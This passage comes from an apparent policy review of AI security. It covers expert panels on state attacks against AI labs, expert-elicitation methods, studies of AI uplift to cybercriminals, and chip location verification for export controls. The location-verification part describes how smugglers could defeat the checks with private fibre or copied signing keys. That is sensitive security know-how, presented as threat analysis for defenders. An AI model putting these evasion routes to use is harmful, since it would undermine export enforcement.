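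The researchers count the other 38 methods as inherited from the 2024 study, but they don't exactly match the 38 in that study. The new list includes seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, which had no separate entries in 2024, and leaves out zero-days at scale.

Participants rated attacks through people and through the software supply chain as especially serious. Three of the 20 had expertise in spying through people, but only one is listed under supply chains. The high supply-chain ratings therefore come largely from participants not listed as specialists in the subject, though they may well know a good deal about it.

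### Attacks that nobody detected or may discuss

Practitioners mostly know about attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose states and criminals each carry out 50 successful attacks, and victims notice 40 of the criminals' attacks but only five of the states'. Practitioners who investigated every noticed case would think states were behind one attack in nine, when the true share is half.

Attackers can keep a method hidden for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day flaw and its public disclosure by someone else.

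RAND accepts this objection and treats it as a reason to interview experts. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that a study based only on detected attacks would systematically underestimate advanced methods, and it warns that its own ratings may still be too low. It expects states to have methods that its experts have never heard of. It also notes that states reuse their tools, so another operation costs them less than developing an attack from scratch.

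Some public evidence supports this reply. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, points out that attackers have breached Iran's secret nuclear programme and most American government agencies. These cases show that strong defences can fail and that states do far more than the public hears about at the time. They don't show how likely a particular method is to work against an AI company.

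Secrecy law limits how much the best-informed experts can help. An official may be able to confirm that states have used a method, but not when, against whom or how often it failed. That confirmation can justify putting the method on the list, but it only weakly supports a rating, because a probability depends on failures as well as successes. Other experts at a workshop also can't properly challenge a claim if its source isn't allowed to give details. Even though attacks can be hidden, a lack of public cases must sometimes count against a method, because otherwise any method could go on the list. RAND limits this problem by requiring more than one expert to testify.

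In the 2026 study, some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that companies needed expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others have never heard of, or they may be used to working in buildings with these protections. If their evidence is secret, they cannot share it to settle the disagreement.

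The participants agreed about strict security more than it first appeared. Both those who wanted it and those who stressed its drawbacks generally did not deny that it would slow research or that the threat was real. They differed on whether the protection was worth the disruption, which depends on how valuable the protected insight is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to the companies.

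### Evidence from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how to get AI companies to adopt security standards. They asked interviewees which security measures companies find hardest to introduce and where government help would be most useful. Companies rarely publish such difficulties. The researchers then searched published sources for precedents for the kinds of cooperation interviewees had suggested.

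For evidence on enforcement, they turned to industries that have had security rules for years. The text refers to seven sets of rules, although the overview table lists eight, from those for chemical plants to those for payment cards. Records from these industries can correct what an expert on AI might expect:

- American electricity companies had voluntary security and reliability standards, but some did not fully follow them. The industry body asked for legal powers and received them in 2005.
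- The office that enforces privacy rules for health records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while the number of incidents and complaints rose sharply.
- Some scanning tools used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

An interviewee who recommends outside audits can explain why they ought to work, while the payment-card case shows one way they have failed. Such comparisons are also limited, because political compromises shaped each set of rules and Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security outcomes to say which approach protects best. Their cases are therefore better evidence of whether companies comply than of whether compliance stops attackers.

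Some gaps in the interviews had more ordinary causes than secrecy law. The researchers approached several dozen federal experts, but some were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking office and its policies were uncertain. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

FedRAMP, one of the eight sets of rules, requires cloud operators to meet security standards and undergo an assessment before American federal agencies may use their services. Delays in approving new operators led some agencies to use services without approval. A similar scheme for AI data centres could have the same problem if demand grew faster than the number of assessors.

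### What cloud operators can see

Cloud operators rent out computers in their data centres, including the AI chips on which many companies train and run their models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these operators as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. It argues on technical grounds that operators could estimate how much computing a customer has used, and distinguish large-scale training from other work, largely from non-confidential data they already have.

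| What the operator observes | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who holds the account and pays | Who uses the results, for example behind a reseller |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Power use | How heavily the chips worked, and whether the load was steady | Which model the customer trained, and for what purpose |
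| Traffic volume | Whether many chips worked together, and how much data left the building | What the data contained, if encrypted |

Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' maximum speed gives an upper limit on a customer's computing, but the actual total depends on the share of that speed achieved. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in typical training work, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of the maximum speed, the total would be about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If a law applied above 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the operator could not tell from chip-hours alone whether the customer had exceeded that threshold. Power readings would help to narrow the range.

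Monitoring traffic volume could also help detect the theft of model weights. RAND assumes frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. An operator might spot such a transfer if the customer doesn't normally send out that much data, though a patient thief could spread it over weeks. Monitoring is far less useful for protecting algorithmic insights, since a valuable one can fit in a few paragraphs.

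When confidential computing is switched on, operators cannot inspect a customer's work. Without it, they may be technically able to, but contracts and privacy law can forbid it. Researchers who ask operators what they "can see" should separate these cases, because a government could change the law or require different contract terms but could not make an operator read data that the hardware keeps hidden.

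Whether the available data are good enough depends on details such as how often operators record power use, how long they keep the records, and how often a normal customer's behaviour looks suspicious. Operators' engineers are the obvious people to ask, but none of the three RAND studies lists cloud operators as a separate category of expert. Some of the security specialists may have worked for one.

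An operator's interests also differ from a chip maker's. A chip maker earns money by selling chips, so it has reason to resist features that could put off foreign buyers. After a sale, it may know little about how the buyer uses the chip, unless the buyer chooses to install monitoring software such as Nvidia's. An operator earns money for as long as its chips keep running and customers trust it with their data, so it has reason to exaggerate the risk that a licensing scheme would shut down working chips by mistake. It also has reason to play down how much it can observe, to reassure customers and to avoid a duty to report them.

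Chip makers and cloud operators would prefer opposite answers to some questions. If export controls stop a company from buying chips, the chip maker loses a sale, but an operator may gain a customer who rents instead. A chip maker might like governments to place checks on cloud customers, while an operator might prefer checks built into the chip, provided they don't cause failures. A technical claim is therefore better supported when a chip maker and an operator both make it than when two chip makers do.

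The comparison is less useful when one company plays both roles. Google designs AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business and trains its own models on them. An engineer there may know about all three, and the company has a commercial interest in each.

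## Can expert judgement be put into numbers and tested?

RAND's experts rated attacks on a numerical scale, but RAND did not test how often they are right on questions with known answers. An engineer who says that a licensing chip would take two years may have a record of accurate estimates, or may always be a year too optimistic. Structured elicitation asks experts for estimates that someone can check later, and one method, Cooke's classical model, also tests the experts on questions with known answers.

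In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the engineer Morgan (2014) reviews when expert elicitation makes sense. Morgan considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate on their own. For example, one reader may take "feasible in the near term" to mean one year and another five. In the slides for *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on the paper, Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research.

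### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers a numerical question alone and in writing.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers without names, such as the median and the range containing the middle half.
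3. The experts answer again. Anyone outside the middle half either defends the answer or changes it.
4. After several rounds, the organisers report a statistic, often the median, as the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. The summaries of answers don't name the respondents, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous one.

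In an early application, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their answers initially ranged from 50 to 5,000, a hundredfold difference, and finally from 167 to 360, about a twofold difference. No event has shown whether the final range was more accurate.

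Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers converged in most of RAND's experiments. Experts may converge because they have read good arguments, or because they dislike being the outlier. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaires.

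The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a modified Delphi that does not aim for consensus. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) gives instructions for using it. Each expert studies the question and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss what the question means and what evidence they have. Afterwards, each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, most often with a simple average.

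Since the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst first has to convert their ranges to the same level. Suppose an engineer's best guess for a licensing chip is 24 months, with a range of 18 to 36 months and 60 per cent confidence. To get a rough 90 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 15 to 42 months.

### Scoring an expert

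The basic forms of Delphi and IDEA do not test whether the experts' estimates are any good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which tests experts with seed questions from their own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analyst does or will soon afterwards. Cooke (2020) describes the method as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

For every question, the expert gives three values, the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles. The expert believes the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the first, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the second (the median), and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the third. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true values across many questions will fall into these intervals in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

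Take an invented expert who answers ten seed questions:

| Interval | Expected share p | True values | Observed share s | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.277 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.531 |

The total of the last column is the relative information, I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p), which measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. It is zero if they match exactly. The analyst multiplies it by twice the number of questions:

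2 × 10 × 0.531 ≈ 10.6.

If the expert's probabilities were right, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the chance of a value of 10.6 or more would be about 0.014. This p-value is the expert's calibration score.

Five of the ten true values fell outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, when only one should have. The expert is overconfident, and the ranges are much too narrow. The misses fall on both sides, so the expert has no clear tendency to guess too high or too low. Someone whose medians were all close to the truth would get the same score if their ranges were too narrow in the same way, so the score does not mean that the expert knows little. It also does not mean that the expert has a 1.4 per cent chance of being well calibrated.

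Ten questions are also too few for the test's chi-squared approximation to be more than rough, because the expected number of true values in each outer interval is only 0.5. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If four of the ten concern the same chip, one wrong belief about it can cause four surprises. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for such dependence.

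### From scores to weights

Experts could protect their calibration score by giving very wide ranges. A forecast that a new chip will take between one week and 50 years will rarely be wrong, but it's useless. Cooke's model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) explains that an expert's weight depends on both scores. The analyst multiplies them and rescales the products so that the weights add up to one. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

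Suppose the overconfident expert, A, has an information score of 2.0. The true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across expert B's intervals, which gives B a calibration score of 0.83, and B's information score is 1.0. For expert C they fall 0, 5, 5 and 0, which gives a calibration score of 0.55, and C's information score is 0.8. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.028 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.44 for C. A therefore gets about 2 per cent of the weight despite having the narrowest ranges, while B gets 64 per cent and C 34 per cent. Equal weighting would give each expert a third. With a cutoff of 0.05, A would drop out.

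The analyst still has to choose what to average. If one engineer's 90 per cent range for a project is 2 to 4 months and another's is 10 to 14, averaging the limits, which are quantiles, gives 6 to 9 months, a range both engineers consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both original ranges, with little probability between them. Cooke, in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the approaches on data from 49 studies and found that averaging quantiles gave the most informative forecasts but reduced their statistical accuracy.

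### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with its students. The teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information for technical questions.

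The same paper reports an early comparison of weighting methods across 45 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raises two objections. The researchers judged the methods by the product of calibration and information, the quantity that Cooke's weights reward. They also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, so the weights were not tested on new questions.

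Cross-validation deals with the second objection. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest. According to an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, Eggstaff and colleagues developed this test for Cooke's collection of studies in 2014. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use on 33 professional studies conducted after 2006. When 80 per cent of the seed questions were used to set the weights, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights doing better in 26 or more would be about 0.001.

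Lin and Cheng (2009) got less favourable results. In 40 studies, they left out one seed question at a time, predicted it using weights based on the others, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights. Cooke and his supporters reply that leaving out single questions is unfair to performance weights. In the example above, if the analyst leaves out one question on which the truth fell below expert A's range, A's calibration score rises from 0.014 to about 0.063. With a cutoff of 0.05, A would then help predict the question that A got wrong.

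This reply explains part of the disagreement, but it also shows how unstable scores from ten questions are. Williams and colleagues mention Bolger and Rowe's related point that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. And the 26 wins are still wins by Cooke's own measure of success.

Performance weights probably help most when a panel contains some poor judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models acting as experts. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. A few seed questions were enough to be useful, and more made the estimates steadier.

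### Expert panels on AI and cyberattacks

Two studies from SaferAI, a French organisation for AI risk management, used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which experts estimated the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware with help from a language model. The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent. They then presented five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test of AI hacking skills, and asked the experts to treat each as the hardest one the model could solve.

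The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were asked. The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the language models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

The experts worked in two groups. In the published answers for the fourth exercise, the final estimates in one group were 60, 55 and 60 per cent, and both experts in the other group gave 33 per cent. The average of the five is 48 per cent, but no expert gave a final estimate between 33 and 55 per cent. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved such exercises would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware projects are messier than isolated exercises. One expert in the higher group moved from 40 to 55 per cent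 after the discussion, so the five estimates are not independent.

Discussion also helped the experts refine their estimates. On the easiest exercise, one expert started at 75 per cent and then moved to 30, within the 25 to 35 range of the other published estimates. The experts also asked how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, which the question didn't specify, so some of the spread came from its wording.

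Murray, Quarks and colleagues followed with a larger study in December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The panel assessed a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by attackers of RAND's class 3, giving two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The researchers then simulated the total damage by drawing on one expert at a time, with each expert equally likely to be chosen.

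The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts gave estimates far from the average without expressing much more uncertainty. This check compares experts with one another rather than with correct answers, and neither study scored its experts on seed questions.

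For the other eight attack scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities differed from the human panel's by 6 per cent on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Its estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times smaller than the panel's. Together, the risk models suggest that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

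Simulating experts with language models costs little and avoids the problem of experts declining to take part. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated experts as a substitute for human panels in risk estimation. It also cites an earlier experiment in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. A more basic drawback for chip studies is that a model trained on public documents has no access to the results of Nvidia's internal tests.

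### Why chip studies have no scored panels

No chip-feasibility study appears to have used Delphi, IDEA or Cooke's model. Ansari acknowledges that his readiness ratings are his own assessment of the literature and do not come from formal elicitation or independent review.

Ansari's main conclusion depends on how long chip development takes. He argues that governments can require new mechanisms only while a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and he expects this period to end between about 2032 and 2036. He uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031, just before his earliest end date, and early 2034, two years after it. The CNAS range comes without a probability, so a policymaker cannot tell from it how likely development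 is to take more than four years. Quantiles from ten chip engineers would provide that probability, and their answers to seed questions would show how far to trust it.

Such a panel would be hard to assemble. Only about one in five of the experts approached for the December study took part. If chip specialists agreed at the same rate, a team would have to approach nearly 50 to get ten, and there may not be 50 people who have worked on secure boot for AI chips. Taking part is also a lot of work. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates per round, and the researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

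Good seed questions are also hard to find, because the most relevant answers are often unpublished. For example, nobody outside Nvidia can score an estimate of the H100's free secure memory. The method can still be used in information security, however. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 application to information security risks.

Expert judgement is harder to put into numbers and test when opponents adapt. Researchers have used Cooke's model on volcanoes and ice sheets, which do not respond to forecasts the way smugglers and state hackers would. An expert may judge correctly how often people have broken into AI chips so far, when few had a reason to. But that record would be a poor guide to the next attack once a licence scheme made 10,000 smuggled chips useless without a break-in.

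### Seed questions that someone could score

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review with its own experiments, recommends asking about quantities that experts might observe directly. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also found little empirical evidence behind most of the choices that elicitation methods involve, so its advice is a reasonable starting point rather than an established rule. Chip security has several quantities of this kind:

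| Possible seed question | Source of the answer | Judgement it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many months passed between the announcement of a named chip and its first general rental by a named cloud operator? | Dated announcements | Schedules |
| By what percentage does confidential computing slow a named model on a named chip? | The analyst's own measurement, kept private until the experts have answered | Performance costs |
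| How many security flaws will Nvidia disclose in its data-centre drivers in the next six months? | Nvidia's security bulletins, six months later | Frequency of flaws |
| How many days passed between researchers' private report of a named attack and the manufacturer's fix? | The researchers' published timeline | Speed of repair |
| How many working days did a hired team need to get past secure boot on a named test board? | A timed laboratory test | Difficulty of attacks |

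A panel would need perhaps ten to fifteen such questions, spread over several companies and products. A study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used 14, according to another article in *Resources*. An expert who looks up the announcements will seem perfectly calibrated on schedules, so the analyst would have to watch the experts answer or choose facts that nobody can find quickly. Companies could supply material for better questions from their archives, such as the planned and actual development times of past security features.

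Researchers could use Cooke's weights and still let experts discuss the questions. In a later paper, Hemming and co-authors show how to add the weights to IDEA. A panel of chip experts could answer the seed questions privately, discuss the real ones, and then give final estimates for the analyst to weight.

A good score on schedules would justify more trust in an engineer's estimate of when a licensing chip could be ready. It would be much weaker evidence that the engineer can estimate how long a state laboratory would need to break the chip. The timed test in the last row is more relevant to that second estimate, but it uses a hired team with a few weeks and a test board, while a state laboratory could spend several years.

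### False precision

Critics can fairly object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. In the pilot, "experts disagree" is a better description than "a 48 per cent chance of success", but the percentage sounds more exact. Multiplying estimates makes this problem worse. The December study multiplies the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack. If the last three were each double their true values, the total would be eight times too high even with a perfect estimate of the chance of success.

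Murray and colleagues answer that published numbers let experts see where they disagree. The pilot supports this. Without the estimates of 60 and 33 per cent, both groups might have agreed that AI gives criminals "some help", and nobody would have noticed their dispute over what hacking exercises prove. This is a reason to publish every expert's estimate and reasoning. It is only a weak reason to publish an average, because when experts disagree about how attacks work, the average of their estimates doesn't represent any of their views.

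Morgan's review adds that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. A panel's quantiles for a tamper-proof casing that no one has built would mostly reflect how confident its members felt. Chip studies would gain most from scored panels on development times, production costs and performance losses, where similar finished projects have recorded results.

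## What could outsiders establish about tracking a chip's location?

Researchers can study some safeguards with ordinary computers and public networks, without waiting for chip companies to share information. One is location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is. Its main purpose is to reveal diversion, the movement of an export-controlled chip to an unauthorised place or user. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such a mechanism on controlled chips. The act was still a proposal in October 2026.

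Two papers share the title *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Brass and Aarne wrote one in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had also worked on the CNAS report about operating licences. They concluded that software-only location verification seemed feasible in the near future. The other paper, the proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, describes a procedure for verifying location, from placing the servers to double-checking suspicious results.

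### What the speed of light settles

The check needs a server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark. It works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes R milliseconds and the chip spends s of them signing, the distance D in kilometres cannot exceed

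D = 200 × (R − s) / 2.

If signing took no time, a 20-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 2,000 km of the landmark that timed it. With several landmarks, the chip has to lie where the circles around them all overlap.

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. An owner can easily delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Tokyo as quickly as a chip in Osaka could. A slow reply might come from Shanghai, or from Osaka over a congested line. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it can't prove that a chip is in China. Brass and Aarne describe it as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are.

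They preferred it to satellite positioning, which is accurate to a few metres but easy to fake. One team built a device for about $200 that fooled GPS receivers. GPS also needs a clear view of the satellites, which a chip inside a data centre rarely has.

The limit of 200 km per millisecond applies to fibre, and a radio or satellite link can come close to 300. A verifier who wants a limit that no technology can beat has to use the higher speed, so a 20-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. To confirm that a chip is within 1,000 km, the verifier would need a reply in 6.7 milliseconds instead of ten. Many chips within that distance could not reply so quickly. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that nearby machines might fail the stricter test in more than half of cases.

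### What researchers have measured on real networks

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. At the speed of light in fibre, the detour adds about 18 milliseconds in each direction. The distance limit is still correct after such a detour, but it is too loose to be much use.

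The interview-based proposal calibrates its distance estimates by having landmarks at known positions ping one another, which shows how far signals usually travel in a given time in that region. The verifier then draws a curve with about 95 per cent of the observed distances below it and uses the curve to estimate each chip's maximum distance from a landmark. For each chip, a landmark takes perhaps 20 measurements and keeps the fastest, which removes most of the delay caused by temporary congestion.

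The calibrated limits are tighter than the physical one but, unlike it, can be wrong. About one observation in 20 came from further away than the curve allows. If ten landmarks measured the same chip and their errors were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one circle was too small. The proposal therefore recommends a published method that still works when some of the landmarks are wrong or compromised.

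Calibration could also let smugglers make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond. A one-way time of ten milliseconds then suggests that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler with a straight private line, such as unused "dark" fibre, could send a reply in the same time from 2,000 km away. Brass and Aarne consider this a real weakness against well-equipped opponents. According to the interview-based proposal, however, such a line takes money and specialist knowledge, and other checks might expose it. Outsiders cannot tell from physics or the accuracy studies how many smugglers would use one.

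The accuracy figures come from research on other uses of the internet, such as finding out where a cloud company stores its customers' files:

- Brass and Aarne cite algorithms with a median error below 10 km, given excellent coverage by landmarks.
- The interview-based proposal cites a median error below 100 km in work by Kohls and Diaz, who used 80 landmarks in Europe.
- It also reports similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

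A median error below 100 km means that at least half of the estimates were that close, but the others may have been much further out. The proposal later describes the European result as accuracy "within a 100km radius", which sounds like a guarantee for every chip. The difference matters near borders, since Kaliningrad in Russia, for example, is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland. The proposal says that coverage needs to be especially dense around Taiwan and the Korean border, but its accuracy figures are for Europe and the United States. It acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

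A wrong estimate could put an honest company under investigation. If smugglers had diverted 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips, a check that flagged all of those and 5 per cent of the rest would flag 6,900 chips, of which only 29 per cent would have been diverted. Under the interview-based proposal, the check would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days. This removes errors that vary from day to day, but it doesn't help a data centre whose provider always sends its traffic through another country.

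### Where the chip's design enters

Everything so far concerns networks, which outsiders can measure, but the signing time s is a property of the chip. Suppose outsiders know only that signing takes between one and six milliseconds. To be safe, they have to assume the fastest case, and a 20-millisecond round trip then gives a limit of 1,900 km. If they knew that signing always took six milliseconds, the limit would be 1,400 km. The five-millisecond uncertainty adds 500 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,760 km from Tokyo, so a landmark in Tokyo could rule out Shanghai only with the 1,400 km limit.

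Locating a chip more precisely requires a much smaller timing uncertainty. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so the illustrative five-millisecond uncertainty would be about 15 times too large for that accuracy.

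Outsiders can narrow this gap by renting a chip, placing a server beside it and timing its signatures. This measures the usual signing time, but a verifier needs the shortest time a cheating owner could achieve, perhaps by running the chip at a higher clock speed. The chip's designer is best placed to know whether the hardware prevents that.

The check could also locate the wrong machine, because most AI chips can't run the procedure themselves and the server's main processor handles it for them. Suppose the processor is in Singapore and the AI chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If the AI chip has to sign every random number, each one travels to Shenzhen and back, and the reply arrives at least 26 milliseconds late. If the AI chip signs only once, to open the connection, and the processor answers the later pings alone, the landmark measures the distance to Singapore and the AI chip's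 location goes undetected. Under the interview-based proposal, the processor should therefore only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. The proposal gives no figure for how fast an existing chip could sign them.

The most serious unknown is how well the chip protects its private key. Someone who copied the key could put it in a cheap computer in a permitted country, which would answer promptly while the real chip worked in China. More landmarks would not help, because the computer really would be in the permitted country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract such keys. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. Tests that small can easily miss a rare misidentification that would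 matter among 100,000 chips.

How much protection the key needs depends on the attacker. Brass and Aarne use a classification from the CNAS report on operating licences, which sorts attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear being caught. They call for "exceptionally secure" software or hardware to enforce export controls against large international companies. Their main finding, that a software-only scheme is feasible and would probably help enforcement, is consistent with this because a modest scheme can still catch careless smugglers. Whether a software-only scheme could also meet their higher standard depends on how secure Nvidia's firmware is.

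The two papers and the experiments leave at least these facts open:

| Unknown | Why it matters | Who could best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible signing time | Each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 km | Chip designer, or in part anyone with a chip |
| Effort needed to copy a key | A copied key defeats the check completely | Chip designer or a laboratory that attacks chips |
| Whether the AI chip can sign every ping | If it can't, the check may locate only the main processor | Chip designer |
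| Usual network routes at each data centre | Permanent detours make honest chips look suspicious | Cloud operators and internet providers |
| How often chips are off, in repair or in transit | A chip that is off can't answer | Cloud operators and distributors |
| How many smugglers would pay for special lines | Determines how tight the calibrated limits can safely be | Nobody yet |

Location checks depend less than operating licences on the manufacturer preventing owners from reloading old firmware. An owner could evade either measure this way, but a chip that stopped responding to location checks would be listed as suspicious.

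### What the experts added

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, was preparing a bill on chip tracking. He said the technology was readily available and Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that independent technical experts agreed. The article doesn't name the experts, give their number, or say whether any had worked on Nvidia's firmware. Their agreement is reasonable support for the general claim, since the chips are publicly known to have signing keys and attestation. It is weak evidence on whether those parts would withstand a determined owner. Foster said the next step was to ask chip and module providers how they would implement the idea.

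Reuters also reported, citing two sources with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes. Google did not respond to a request for comment. Its tracking shows that a company can keep track of chips on a large scale, but Google does this in buildings it owns and on a network it runs. A smuggler would control the building and the machine around the chip, and would want the check to fail.

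The seven professors had backgrounds in network measurement and security, so they could judge whether the landmarks and calibration would work. They had no evident access to the inside of an AI chip, and the proposal relies on chip designers for that part.

Brass and Aarne relied on their own judgement about what manufacturers would accept. They wrote that adding the feature did not appear "particularly onerous" for chip makers, either as software or as a component, though chip makers would probably rather not give up space on the chip. Nvidia has since built a tool that estimates location from delays to its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company now requires cloud operators outside the United States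 to run it. The outsiders were evidently right that software on existing chips could perform a delay check, but this does not show how well the check resists a cheating owner.

### Costs and the CSET simulation

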